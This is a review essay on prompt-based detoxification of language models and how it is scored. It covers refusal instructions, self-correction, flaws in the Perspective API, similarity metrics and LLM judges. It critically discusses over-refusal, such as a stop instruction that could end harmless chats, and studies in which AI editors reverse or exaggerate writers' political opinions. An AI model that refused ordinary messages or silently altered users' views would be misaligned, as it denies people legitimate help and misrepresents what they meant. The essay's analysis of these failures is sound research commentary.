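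The paper doesn't describe how the unprompted messages were formatted. If the open models received them as bare text, without the chat markers, the table exaggerates the gap between these models and those from OpenAI and Google, which people can normally use only through a chat interface. The table would also exaggerate the benefit of the instructions described next, because those prompts did include the markers.

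### Two instructions that reduced hateful replies

Piot and Parapar tried two zero-shot instructions on LLaMA 2 and Mistral. Both instructions define hate speech and say the assistant should make a safe space for everyone. The "stop" instruction tells the model to answer any hateful message with the sentence "I cannot engage with this conversation." The other asks for counter-speech, which it describes as responding with empathy and an alternative view. The researchers also fine-tuned both models to give a fixed refusal. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled hateful.

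| Model and dataset | No instruction | Counter-speech instruction | Stop instruction | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2, CONAN | 68.2% | 11.1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| LLaMA 2, DGHS | 34.6% | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Mistral, CONAN | 59.3% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 21.0% |
| Mistral, DGHS | 42.6% | 8.2% | 0.7% | 20.1% |

Mistral's own "safe prompt", which asks in general terms for care, respect and positivity, was much less effective. It lowered the share from 59.3% to 27.5% on CONAN and from 42.6% to 18.2% on DGHS. It may have worked less well because it doesn't mention hate speech or include instructions for handling a hateful message.

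The counter-speech instruction probably worked better than the table suggests. Annotators read 100 replies per model and dataset. They found no hateful replies from LLaMA 2, and four from Mistral on CONAN but none on DGHS. In the same samples, the classifier flagged 5% to 10% of LLaMA 2's replies and 18% to 19% of Mistral's. The classifier seems to have mislabeled objections as hate, as with Gemini Pro.

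Between 93% and 100% of the replies in these samples were counter-speech. A few missed the point of the message or invented facts. One reply to the complaint about the award claimed that its name stood for "Mobile Original Beatbox Operator", when it stands for "Music of Black Origin". A false correction like this isn't toxic, but it could make the chatbot's whole objection easy to dismiss.

Nobody rated how fluent, relevant or persuasive the replies were. A model needs none of these qualities to follow the stop instruction, because it can simply repeat one sentence. It would get a perfect score in this test even if it gave that sentence in reply to every message, including harmless ones.

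All the messages were hateful, so the results don't measure how often the stop instruction would end ordinary conversations. If a chatbot received 10,000 messages, of which 100 were hateful, and the instruction also stopped a hypothetical 2% of the ordinary ones, it would wrongly end 198 conversations and rightly end at most 100. A website would need to measure the real rate before adopting the instruction.

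### Politely worded hate

The researchers also had LLaMA 2 rewrite 100 CONAN messages in polite language, and people corrected the drafts that had lost the hateful meaning. Two assessors judged all 100 final versions to be hateful, but the classifier flagged only 17 of them, compared with 75 of the originals.

Annotators then read the replies to the polite versions and found hate in 26% of LLaMA 2's, 18% of LLaMA 3's, 15% of Mistral's, 6% of Gemini Pro's and 4% of GPT-4's. Piot and Parapar conclude that a polite tone provokes fewer hateful replies. This is plausible for the open models, but the comparison is uneven because only the classifier labelled the replies to the original wording of these 100 messages. For GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, annotators found slightly more hateful replies to the polite versions than the classifier found to the originals (3% for GPT-4 and 1% for Gemini Pro).

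Some of the polite versions also make much weaker claims than the originals. "Refugees are a burden on our society" became a statement that their arrival "can create additional challenges and strains on resources". A person could say this without hating refugees, so a model that agreed with it wouldn't necessarily be endorsing hatred. The same problem arises in rewriting other people's posts.

The counter-speech instruction worked about as well on polite messages as on blunt ones, reducing hateful replies to 1% for LLaMA 2 and 5% for Mistral. With the stop instruction, 90% of LLaMA 2's replies and 70% of Mistral's were attempts to end the conversation. When instructed to look for hatred, the models therefore detected it in many polite messages that the classifier missed.

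### Counting the worst of 25 continuations

Most research on a model's own toxicity uses the test from RealToxicityPrompts, in which the model continues each prompt 25 times. The test measures the most toxic of these continuations because a chatbot with many users will eventually produce its rarer outputs.

This makes toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation) much higher than the chance that any one reply is toxic. If each continuation has the same chance $q$ of being toxic, then:

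$$\text{TP} = 1-(1-q)^{25}$$

A toxicity probability of 0.41 corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.021, or one toxic continuation in 48. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the average rate is higher than this formula suggests.

*UniDetox* uses prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups that are often prejudiced without being rude, in its version of the test. Each continuation was at most 20 tokens. The paper is mainly about a training method, but its comparison includes two standing instructions placed before each prompt. The short one is to write respectful, neutral and safe text without harmful or biased content. The long one repeats this in four sentences and lists what to avoid, including racist, sexist, toxic and illegal content.

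The table gives the toxicity probability for each model. The scores in the first three columns come from Perspective and cover prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The scores in the last three come from Detoxify, a freely available toxicity classifier, and cover prompts about people with disabilities.

| Model | Perspective, no instruction | Short | Long | Detoxify, no instruction | Short | Long |
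| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

For GPT-2 XL, the short instruction lowered the Perspective figure by only 0.02, about as much as the results varied between runs. The long instruction raised it. Only OPT clearly benefited, and the short instruction again worked better than the long one.

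### Why base models may ignore an instruction

The first four models in the table are base models, trained only to predict the next word of a text. Models usually learn to follow instructions through further training on requests and good responses, known as instruction tuning. For a base model, "avoid harmful content" is just text to continue, and the most likely continuation doesn't have to follow the instruction. The long instruction may even have made the output more toxic, because it contained words like "racist" and "sexist", which could make those subjects more likely to come up.

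*UniDetox* suggests that the poor results may be due to a lack of instruction tuning, and tests an instruction-tuned model, LLaMA-2-7B-chat, to check. On the prompts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, one of the two instructions lowered this model's toxicity probability, as scored by Detoxify, from 0.39 to 0.32. On the prompts about disabilities, neither instruction had much effect. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have helped the model use the instructions, but not reliably.

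The chat model was also less toxic than the base model without any instruction. On the disability prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.26, compared with 0.49 for the base model. Meta's additional training therefore reduced toxicity far more than either instruction did.

As a side effect, the long instruction lowered the base LLaMA-2's accuracy on the MMLU exam from 41.7% to 37.2%, but the chat model's accuracy barely changed (43.4% to 43.1%). The short instruction raised the base model's perplexity from 8.6 to 15.6, which suggests less natural text.

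The variety of wording fell sharply in every model. The ratio of distinct words to text length was between 0.23 and 0.26 without an instruction, between 0.15 and 0.19 with the short one, and between 0.10 and 0.12 with the long one. This drop is suspiciously similar across five very different models. If the researchers counted the instruction as part of each output, its words would repeat in all 25 continuations and lower the ratio, especially when the instruction is long. The researchers don't report whether the continuations were relevant to the prompts.

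An instruction placed before a conversation is often called a system prompt, and a system prompt can also raise toxicity if it encourages hostility.

### Self-diagnosis and self-debiasing

A prompt can also ask a model to judge its own text. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) developed an early version of this in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*. For self-diagnosis, they showed a model a text, asked whether it contained a certain kind of harmful language, such as a threat, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. Larger models were generally more accurate.

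Their second method, self-debiasing, uses this knowledge while the model is writing. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every possible next word $w$ twice. The first calculation uses the text so far, $x$. The second puts a sentence before it announcing that the text contains, for example, a threat. If a word becomes more likely after that announcement, the method makes it less likely in the actual output:

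$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{announcement}, x)$$

$$\tilde{p}(w \mid x) \propto \alpha(w)\, p(w \mid x), \qquad \alpha(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0\\ e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} & \text{if } \Delta(w) < 0\end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method suppresses a word. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.30 after the announcement. Then $\Delta$ is −0.20, and with $\lambda = 10$ the method multiplies the insult's probability by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. A neutral word that becomes less likely after the announcement keeps its original weight.

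Self-debiasing needs no training or worked examples, but it isn't a prompt-only method in the sense used here, because it changes how the model picks each word. Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot can't use it. It also requires two calculations for every word, which *UniDetox* describes as a drawback.

The method reduced toxicity in GPT-2 XL, the base model that hardly responded to a safety instruction in the later study. This makes sense because the announcement describes a hostile text rather than giving an instruction, and a base model is good at predicting how such a text would continue. The method then steers away from that prediction. Schick and colleagues also checked fluency and found that perplexity rose somewhat with stronger suppression.

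### A reminder and a self-check on newer models

*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of an edit to model weights, tested two prompt-based methods as baselines on models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. Self-Reminder adds a reminder to respond responsibly, and Self-Examination has the model check whether its own response is harmful. Other researchers had developed both as defences against users who try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers.

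Duan and colleagues used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a newer multilingual collection. They report an average toxicity score from Detoxify instead of the worst of 25 attempts, so their figures aren't comparable with the previous study's.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts, no method | Reminder | Self-check | PolygloToxicityPrompts, no method | Reminder | Self-check |
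| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-base | 0.452 | 0.343 | 0.243 | 0.614 | 0.510 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-14B-base | 0.469 | 0.423 | 0.242 | 0.552 | 0.486 | 0.225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 | 0.359 | 0.248 | 0.643 | 0.523 | 0.175 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 | 0.395 | 0.276 | 0.459 | 0.413 | 0.285 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, the reminder reduced toxicity by 7% to 24% and the self-check by 35% to 48%. The self-check, which doesn't change the model's weights, did almost as well as the researchers' own weight edit in most cases, and better in two of the eight comparisons.

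The two Qwen models are base models, and the other two appear to be, judging by their names. The reminder worked better on them than the safety instructions did on most of the older base models. Developers now often include questions, answers and instructions in pretraining text, so the distinction between base and instruction-tuned models may be less clear than it was for GPT-2. The better results could also be due to differences in the prompts and scores.

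It is less clear whether the self-checked replies were useful. Self-examination was originally a filter, in which the model classifies a finished response as harmful or harmless and the system can then withhold it. If Duan and colleagues replaced harmful responses with a refusal, the refusals would score as non-toxic without continuing the prompt.

The published quality measures don't show whether the answers to toxic prompts were relevant. For Qwen3-8B-base, the fluency score was 5.414 in all three conditions (no method, the reminder and the self-check), and perplexity was 10.60, 10.62 and 10.62 respectively. Such small differences suggest that the researchers measured general writing ability on ordinary text, where a safety check would rarely have an effect. The scores are therefore evidence only that the prompts don't damage the model's language.

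### Revising a reply up to ten times

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, tested whether a chatbot can also correct its own toxic replies. They asked Zephyr, an instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, to complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts with non-toxic content. In each later round, they told it to evaluate the toxicity of its previous completion and write a less toxic one. The conversation lasted ten rounds, with no outside feedback about what was wrong.

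Toxicity, as measured by Perspective, fell over the first few rounds and levelled off by about the sixth. The paper shows the scores only in a graph. The model's replies were less toxic with the instructions than without any, and the rounds after the first reduced toxicity further. But a website would have to generate about six replies to get the full benefit, and users would wait longer for an answer.

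To look for an explanation, Liu and colleagues estimated the model's uncertainty with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same prompt several times. This estimate generally fell from round to round. They argue that the repeated instruction activates a "non-toxic" concept inside the model, and that this makes the model more certain of its answer.

To test the link, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether uncertainty had fallen between two rounds, based on the change in how closely the model's internal activity matched a pattern associated with toxicity. The classifier was right on 83% of 400 test prompts. This shows that the two changes tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other, since both could result from the growing number of instructions in the conversation.

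Their mathematical argument is weaker. They assume that the question, the instructions and the model's answers are independent of each other, although each answer depends on what came before. Under this assumption, every extra round multiplies the probability of the non-toxic concept by a number below 1. They use this to explain why later instructions matter less than the first, but it also means that this probability approaches zero while the replies become less toxic. They avoid the contradiction only by assuming, from their experiments, that the non-toxic concept always remains more likely than the toxic one.

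Another, less favorable explanation for the fall in uncertainty is that the model settles on one bland completion and repeats it with small changes. Its answers would then vary less in meaning, and their toxicity would level off. Liu and colleagues don't report whether the completions remained fluent or still fitted the beginning of the sentence, so their results can't rule this out. The instruction each time is only to make the text less toxic, and after several rounds the easiest way to do that may be to say less about the subject.

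A better revision prompt might ask for a less toxic reply that still answers the user. People could then compare the first and last replies for toxicity and for how well they answer the user. The first reply would serve the same purpose as the original text in a rewriting study, except when the user's message has no useful answer.

### What carries over from stereotyped answers

Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach to reduce social stereotypes in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In one version, the model first explained which answers relied on invalid assumptions and then chose an answer. In the other, it chose an answer, and they then asked it to remove bias from its answer and choose again. Both versions reduced stereotyped answers across nine kinds of social group,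 and asking again worked better than asking for an explanation first. Both use only prompts, without worked examples.

Stereotyping is different from toxicity. The questions came from the BBQ dataset, where a question might involve a grandfather and his grandson outside a phone shop, and which of them was bad with technology. If the text doesn't say, "the grandfather" is a stereotyped answer, but it contains no rude words and a toxicity classifier would not flag it. In this respect, stereotyping is more like politely worded hate speech than swearing.

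The study supports the idea that a model can correct a harmful answer when asked to reconsider it. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in conversation, because each question includes a safe option, "can't be determined", that the model only has to select. A chatbot revising a hostile reply has to write a new one that still responds to the user's message.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that this difference matters. They also used BBQ questions, and the model reached its best performance after the first instruction, while the toxic completions needed about six rounds. (The jailbreak test, in which the model only had to say whether a response was harmful, was also finished after one round.)

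Both studies used only BBQ questions for which the text doesn't contain the answer. "Can't be determined" was therefore always correct, and a model that had become too cautious to answer any question about a social group would have received a perfect score. BBQ also has versions of its questions in which the text gives the answer, such as one where a grandson says he can't use his phone. Those would test whether a model that has learned to avoid stereotypes can still answer correctly.

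## How well the scores track human judgement and meaning

Most of the comparisons so far depend on automatic scores for toxicity, similarity and fluency. Researchers found that toxicity scores generally matched human ratings best and fluency scores worst. Similarity scores are the biggest problem for rewriting, because a rewrite can reverse the writer's opinion and still score highly.

### What a Perspective score means

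Perspective became the standard measure of toxicity partly because it was free and fast. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to test language models and 29 to filter their training data.

Jigsaw adjusted Perspective scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so a score doesn't show how many readers would object to a text or how severe its toxicity is. Hartmann and colleagues reject reading a score as a share of readers, but researchers often do so. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for example, interprets 0.7 as meaning that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

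Suppose that a score of 0.7 did mean a 70% chance of toxicity in that balanced dataset. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean a much lower chance:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.12 \qquad\qquad \text{probability} = \frac{0.12}{1.12} \approx 0.11$$

Hate intensity reduction (HIR) subtracts one score from another, so it treats a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 as equal to a fall from 0.4 to 0.1. There is no evidence that readers would see the two improvements as equal.

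The published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the annotators whose labels underlie the scores could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would miss an insult at the end of a long chatbot reply.

### Updates that changed old results

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by scoring old texts again. In the original RealToxicityPrompts data, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic. In February 2023, only 11,676 did. (The paper describes this as a 49% drop, but these counts give 46%.)

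They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which changed 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place with the same outputs.

Scores for methods that reduce toxicity also changed. UDDIA, one such method, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same outputs scored 23.6% a few months later. The change varied by method, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct old results.

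Perspective changes between versions, so a score from 2020, such as the one for GPT-3 in RealToxicityPrompts, is not comparable with one from 2025. Comparisons within a single study are safer if the researchers scored everything at about the same time. But fixed cut-offs, such as the minimum fall of 0.2 that Agarwal and colleagues required, remain a problem because a rewrite could pass under one version and fail under the next.

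### Errors on groups, dialects and languages

*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that Perspective gave "I am a man" a toxicity score of 0.20 and "I am a woman" 0.42 in August 2017, and that the tool had improved greatly three years later. Other errors remained. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective overrated the toxicity of African-American English, posts by or about LGBTQ people, and slurs that a group has reclaimed. It also labelled objections to hate as hateful and missed hatred that readers can recognise only with background knowledge.

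Scores also differ between languages. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 for toxicity, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A system that left the Hindi insult in place would therefore appear to have removed nearly all the toxicity.

These errors can distort the results of rewriting. If naming a group raises the score, a model can lower it by replacing "gay men" with "people", even if the sentence remains as hostile. If dialect raises the score, translating a harmless comment into standard English will look like detoxification.

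Agreement between toxicity classifiers is not strong evidence that they are right. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that on a set of tweets, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those from OpenAI's moderation tool. But Detoxify was trained on data published by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, so the two classifiers may share many errors.

### Perspective's closure

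Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company says demand for standalone tools of this kind has fallen, and it is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own replacement, so that a single company can't change or withdraw it. They set out ten requirements, five technical and five about governance. On the technical side, every result should be tied to a fixed version of the tool, and the developers should state exactly what it measures. The tool should account for who is speaking to whom, reflect how much people disagree about a text, and have separate test results for each language. The governance requirements are independence from the systems it evaluates, open training data, a say for the communities most affected,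 outside audits, and funding from several institutions.

No existing classifier meets these requirements. Detoxify uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI can change its moderation model without changing its name in the API. With newer open models such as Llama Guard, the user defines harmful content in a prompt. This is more flexible, but two studies with different prompts would measure different things.

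In the meantime, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with clear version numbers. They have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help people check old findings but won't include scores for new rewrites. From January 2027, researchers won't be able to calculate Agarwal and colleagues' version of HIR for a new system, because it requires Perspective scores for both the source and the output.

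The case for independence is convincing, but a replacement for Perspective may not be more accurate. Hartmann and colleagues did not build or test one, or estimate its cost. They acknowledge that Perspective's failures are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that Perspective outperformed academic hate speech models in realistic tests.

### Similarity scores and reversed opinions

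Ghafouri and colleagues found that similarity scores are poor at telling apart opposing views on the same subject. An invented source sentence shows why shared words are a problem: "We should not let those idiots build a hostel on our street."

| Rewrite | Words shared with the source | Same opinion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We should let those people build a hostel on our street." | 10 | No |
| "I oppose their plan for a hostel near my home." | 2 | Yes |

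The simplest kind of similarity score counts words. If no word repeats within a sentence, the cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two sentence lengths. The source has 12 words and the rewrites have 11 and 10:

$$\text{reversed: } \frac{10}{\sqrt{12 \times 11}} \approx 0.87 \qquad\qquad \text{faithful: } \frac{2}{\sqrt{12 \times 10}} \approx 0.18$$

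Both rewrites are polite and fluent, so the joint score J would also be 0.87 for the reversal and 0.18 for the faithful version.

The embedding models that researchers use recognise paraphrases, so they would score the faithful version much higher than 0.18. But they have a milder form of the same weakness. According to *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), the main challenge in searching for arguments by stance is telling apart opposing arguments about the same claim, because they share so many words. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) describes a test that uses examples much like the hostel pair. For each statement, a language model writes one version that reverses the stance in nearly the same words and another that keeps the stance in new words. A similar test would work well for detoxification metrics.

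A second problem with similarity scores is that a good rewrite should differ from its source. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) describes a test set of 500 rewrites with large changes in style and some errors in content. Many similarity metrics showed no correlation with human judgement on this set because they didn't account for the style change the task required, and so couldn't separate it from the errors. The paper also shows that the choice of test data can alter the conclusion. A similarity score may look quite accurate on lightly edited sentences but fail on free paraphrases, which zero-shot prompts often produce.

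### Testing the metrics in nine languages

The largest test specific to detoxification is *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, by Protasov, Babakov and colleagues. It uses 16,600 human-rated pairs of toxic sentences and rewrites from the 2024 TextDetox contest, covering 20 systems and 100 source sentences in each of nine languages. It measures agreement between metrics and human raters with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a metric and the raters put the outputs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

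They compared the contest's 2024 scores with the new ones that the organisers adopted in 2025:

| Quality | 2024 score | New score | Which agreed better with people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | ChrF, which counts letter sequences shared with the human rewrite | XCOMET-lite, a small model for grading translations | XCOMET-lite |
| Meaning | Similarity to the source | Similarity to the source (weight 0.4) and to the human rewrite (weight 0.6) | The 2024 score had the highest correlation in five languages |
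| Toxicity | Probability that the output is non-toxic | The same probability, compared with the source and the human rewrite | The new score, except in English |
| Joint score | Product of the three 2024 scores | Product of the three new scores | The new score in all nine languages |

ChrF made up a third of the 2024 formula and was meant to represent fluency, but it had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. XCOMET-lite was better, but its agreement with human ratings was still weak in German and Hindi and only moderate in Amharic and Russian.

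The researchers had expected the comparison with a human rewrite to help measure meaning, and were surprised that it did not. They suggest that the raters may have been too generous to outputs that stayed close to the source. That is possible, but a metric's designers should be slow to blame the raters when the ratings agree better with a simpler metric.

Protasov and colleagues recommend multiplying the XCOMET-lite score, the weighted similarity score and the relative toxicity score. This combination agreed best with human judgements in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian. In Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian, leaving out the similarity score gave slightly better agreement. XCOMET-lite already compares the output with the source and the human rewrite, so it may capture enough of the meaning by itself.

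The recommended scores all need a human rewrite of each sentence, so a website can't use them on new comments. The data came from a contest about swearing and open insults, where a rewriter rarely has to change the writer's opinion. Good agreement with people on these sentences is therefore weak evidence that a metric would detect when a rewrite turns an attack on a religion into a defence of it.

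The rankings may not hold for other data either. On the contest's Russian sentences, nearly all the LLM judges matched human judgements of toxicity more closely than the new classifier score did. On an older Russian dataset with 875 sentences and 15 systems, a similar score did better than both LLM judges tested.

### Language models as judges

Before choosing the judge for the 2025 contest, Dementieva and colleagues compared six general models, including GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, with two small models that they had fine-tuned on 12,279 human ratings. In most languages, scores from the fine-tuned Llama 3.1, which has only 8 billion weights, correlated better with human ratings than the larger models' scores did, for both meaning and toxicity. Still, no correlation in their charts reached 0.7 for meaning or 0.8 for toxicity.

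The small model also had an advantage over the others. In the closely related tests by Protasov and colleagues, the fine-tuned judge was trained on human ratings of 14 systems and tested on ratings of the other 6. All the systems had rewritten the same sentences, so its training data included ratings of other rewrites of each test sentence. A test on new sentences would show how much of its lead came from this.

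Relative to the automatic metrics, general models did better at judging toxicity than meaning. For meaning, the weighted similarity score agreed with people better than any of the six general models in six of the nine languages. For toxicity, the classifier beat all six only in Chinese. An LLM judge is therefore not always better than a similarity score, even though it can follow instructions about what counts as the same meaning.

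The instructions were brief. For meaning, the prompt asked whether two texts differed significantly and gave one example of each answer. In the example of different meanings, a sentence calling a political party a gang of idiots became "They just dont know their stuff". Neither example reversed an opinion. A judge might still notice a reversal, but the tests don't measure how often.

Fluency was the hardest quality to judge, and no general model's correlation with human ratings reached 0.35 in any language. Part of the difficulty is that most of the outputs were fluent. In the training data, people had rated 11,295 rewrites as fluent and only 984 as not fluent, so a judge that always answers "fluent" would be right 92% of the time without detecting a single bad sentence. When Dementieva and colleagues fine-tuned models on these ratings, the models learned to do exactly that. (Protasov and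 colleagues, who seem to have used nearly the same data, report that a fine-tuned model had the highest correlation of all on English fluency. The two papers don't explain the difference.)

The contest used XCOMET-lite for fluency instead. Its correlations look low partly for a mathematical reason. If a share $p$ of the human ratings is positive, and a metric gives every output a different score, the highest possible Spearman correlation is:

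$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)} = \sqrt{3 \times 0.92 \times 0.08} \approx 0.47$$

Even a metric that ranked every fluent sentence above every bad one would score only 0.47 if the test ratings were as uneven as the training ratings. This limit doesn't apply to a judge that answers in the same categories as the human raters, so it doesn't explain the language models' low scores.

LLM judges also tend to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and their own writing (*AMEND*, 2026). The last of these biases is the most worrying for studies in which the same model writes and grades the text, as GPT-4o mini did for ParaDeHate.

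### Does AI editing change the opinion in a post?

A more direct way to check meaning is to measure the opinion in a text before and after a model edits it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues did this with nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. The models improved tweets about six contested subjects and turned short arguments about eight subjects into posts, with abortion in both sets. They had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

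Five classifiers together scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On human-written texts, their combined result was correct for 87% of tweets and 90% of arguments.

The models shifted opinions in consistent directions, for example in favour of feminism and gun control and against atheism and the death penalty. Some edited posts ended up on the other side of the issue. The table gives the share of posts that switched sides in the more common direction for Gemma 3 12B, and for two other models for comparison.

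| Subject and direction | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feminism, against to in favour | 61% | 42% | 19% |
| Climate change, denying to acknowledging | 57% | 37% | 15% |
| Gun control, against to in favour | 32% | 22% | 21% |
| Death penalty, in favour to against | 22% | 14% | 11% |
| Atheism, in favour to against | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| Abortion (tweets), against to in favour | 17% | 11% | 6% |

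Changes in the opposite direction never exceeded 6.4%. They were much rarer except with GPT-5.6 Luna on atheism, where they were slightly more common (about 4%, compared with 2%). GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model and the only proprietary one, usually reversed fewer posts than the others, but it reversed about one in five on feminism and gun control.

Some of these reversals could be errors by the classifiers, which were least accurate on feminism (82%). Random errors would have produced changes in both directions, so they can't explain the pattern. But the classifiers might mistake a cheerful tone for support, and no people rated the posts. In some of the printed examples, the reversal is unmistakable. Llama 3.1 8B turned a tweet calling abortion murder into one with the hashtag "ProChoice", and Ministral replaced a hashtag that called climate change a hoax with "ClimateAction".

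#### What happens in a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated what could happen if many people used the same model to edit their posts. In their mathematical model, each user's opinion is a mixture of their original opinion, with weight $\lambda$, and the opinions in other people's posts. Editing keeps a share $m$ of the opinion in each post and pulls the rest towards the AI model's own neutral point $\nu$. If everyone uses the AI, is equally stubborn and has balanced influence, the long-run shift in average opinion is:

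$$\text{long-run shift} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \underbrace{(1-m)(\nu - \bar{x})}_{\text{shift from editing once}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average original opinion. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, $m$ is 0.9, $\nu$ is 0.8 and $\bar{x}$ is 0.4. Editing everyone's posts once shifts the average by 0.04, but the long-run shift is about 0.11, because people respond to edited posts and a model then edits their responses.

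The researchers then applied Gemma's measured effect on posts about abortion to a simulated Twitter network of about 81,000 users, 60% of whom let the model edit everything they wrote. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the one-off shift. The simulation shows how a small bias could grow, but it is not evidence that this has happened on a real website.

#### Evidence from human readers

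In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people judge the opinions instead. In their main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political issues and also edited AI versions until these reflected their views. Other people then rated both without knowing which was which. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme but 3.7 points less angry.

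The distortion was smaller but still clear when the model only had to rewrite the writer's full paragraph. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect on how extreme the writers seemed, so a better prompt may not solve the problem, at least for general editing.

The writers' approval was a poor safeguard. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases and changed it only 23% of the time, although most said they wouldn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme.

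In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that language models changed the meaning of student essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's version said that America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which assumes that the cars will eventually be worthwhile. The paper's average results are less conclusive than such examples because they come from sentence embeddings, which also reflect style.

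#### What this implies for detoxification

None of these studies reports how often detoxification reverses a post's opinion. The prompts in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study asked for a better, more engaging or more polished post, which may lead a model to add enthusiasm. A detoxification prompt asks for a narrower change, but hateful posts are harder to rewrite, and a model may be more likely to replace the opinion when told to "make this acceptable" than when told to "make this more polished".

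The closest evidence comes from *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026), a study of edits that make arguments more appropriate for a discussion. It reports that language models often scatter changes across a text and notably alter its meaning, while people make self-contained edits that preserve the meaning. The researchers trained a model to suggest edits one sentence at a time, so the writer can accept or reject each one. After several rounds of editing, the text was almost as appropriate as after a full rewrite.

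Together, the editing studies make it more likely that the reversals in HateRephrase and GPT-DETOX are part of a general tendency. They also show that tone and opinion can change independently. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' study found the same paragraphs both less angry and more extreme in position, and a toxicity score would have detected only the drop in anger.

### What an adequate evaluation would report

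A study of zero-shot rewriting should sort every output into categories before calculating an average. Here is what the results could look like for 200 hateful posts, with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Posts |
| --- | --- |
| The model refused | 24 |
| The rewrite was still toxic | 16 |
| The rewrite reversed the writer's position | 30 |
| The rewrite lost the main claim without reversing it | 40 |
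| The rewrite was non-toxic and kept the main claim | 90 |

If a toxicity classifier made no mistakes and counted the refusals as non-toxic, the style accuracy would be 184 out of 200, or 92%. Only 45% of the outputs are successful rewrites. Dropping the refusals would raise that share to 51%, so the study should report how many refusals there were.

Studies should also publish the same scores for the unchanged posts. In ParaDeHate, these already had a style accuracy of 31%, which a reader needs to know to judge a rewriter's score of 92%. Including some unchanged posts and human rewrites among the texts that people rate would show whether the raters can tell good rewrites from bad ones.

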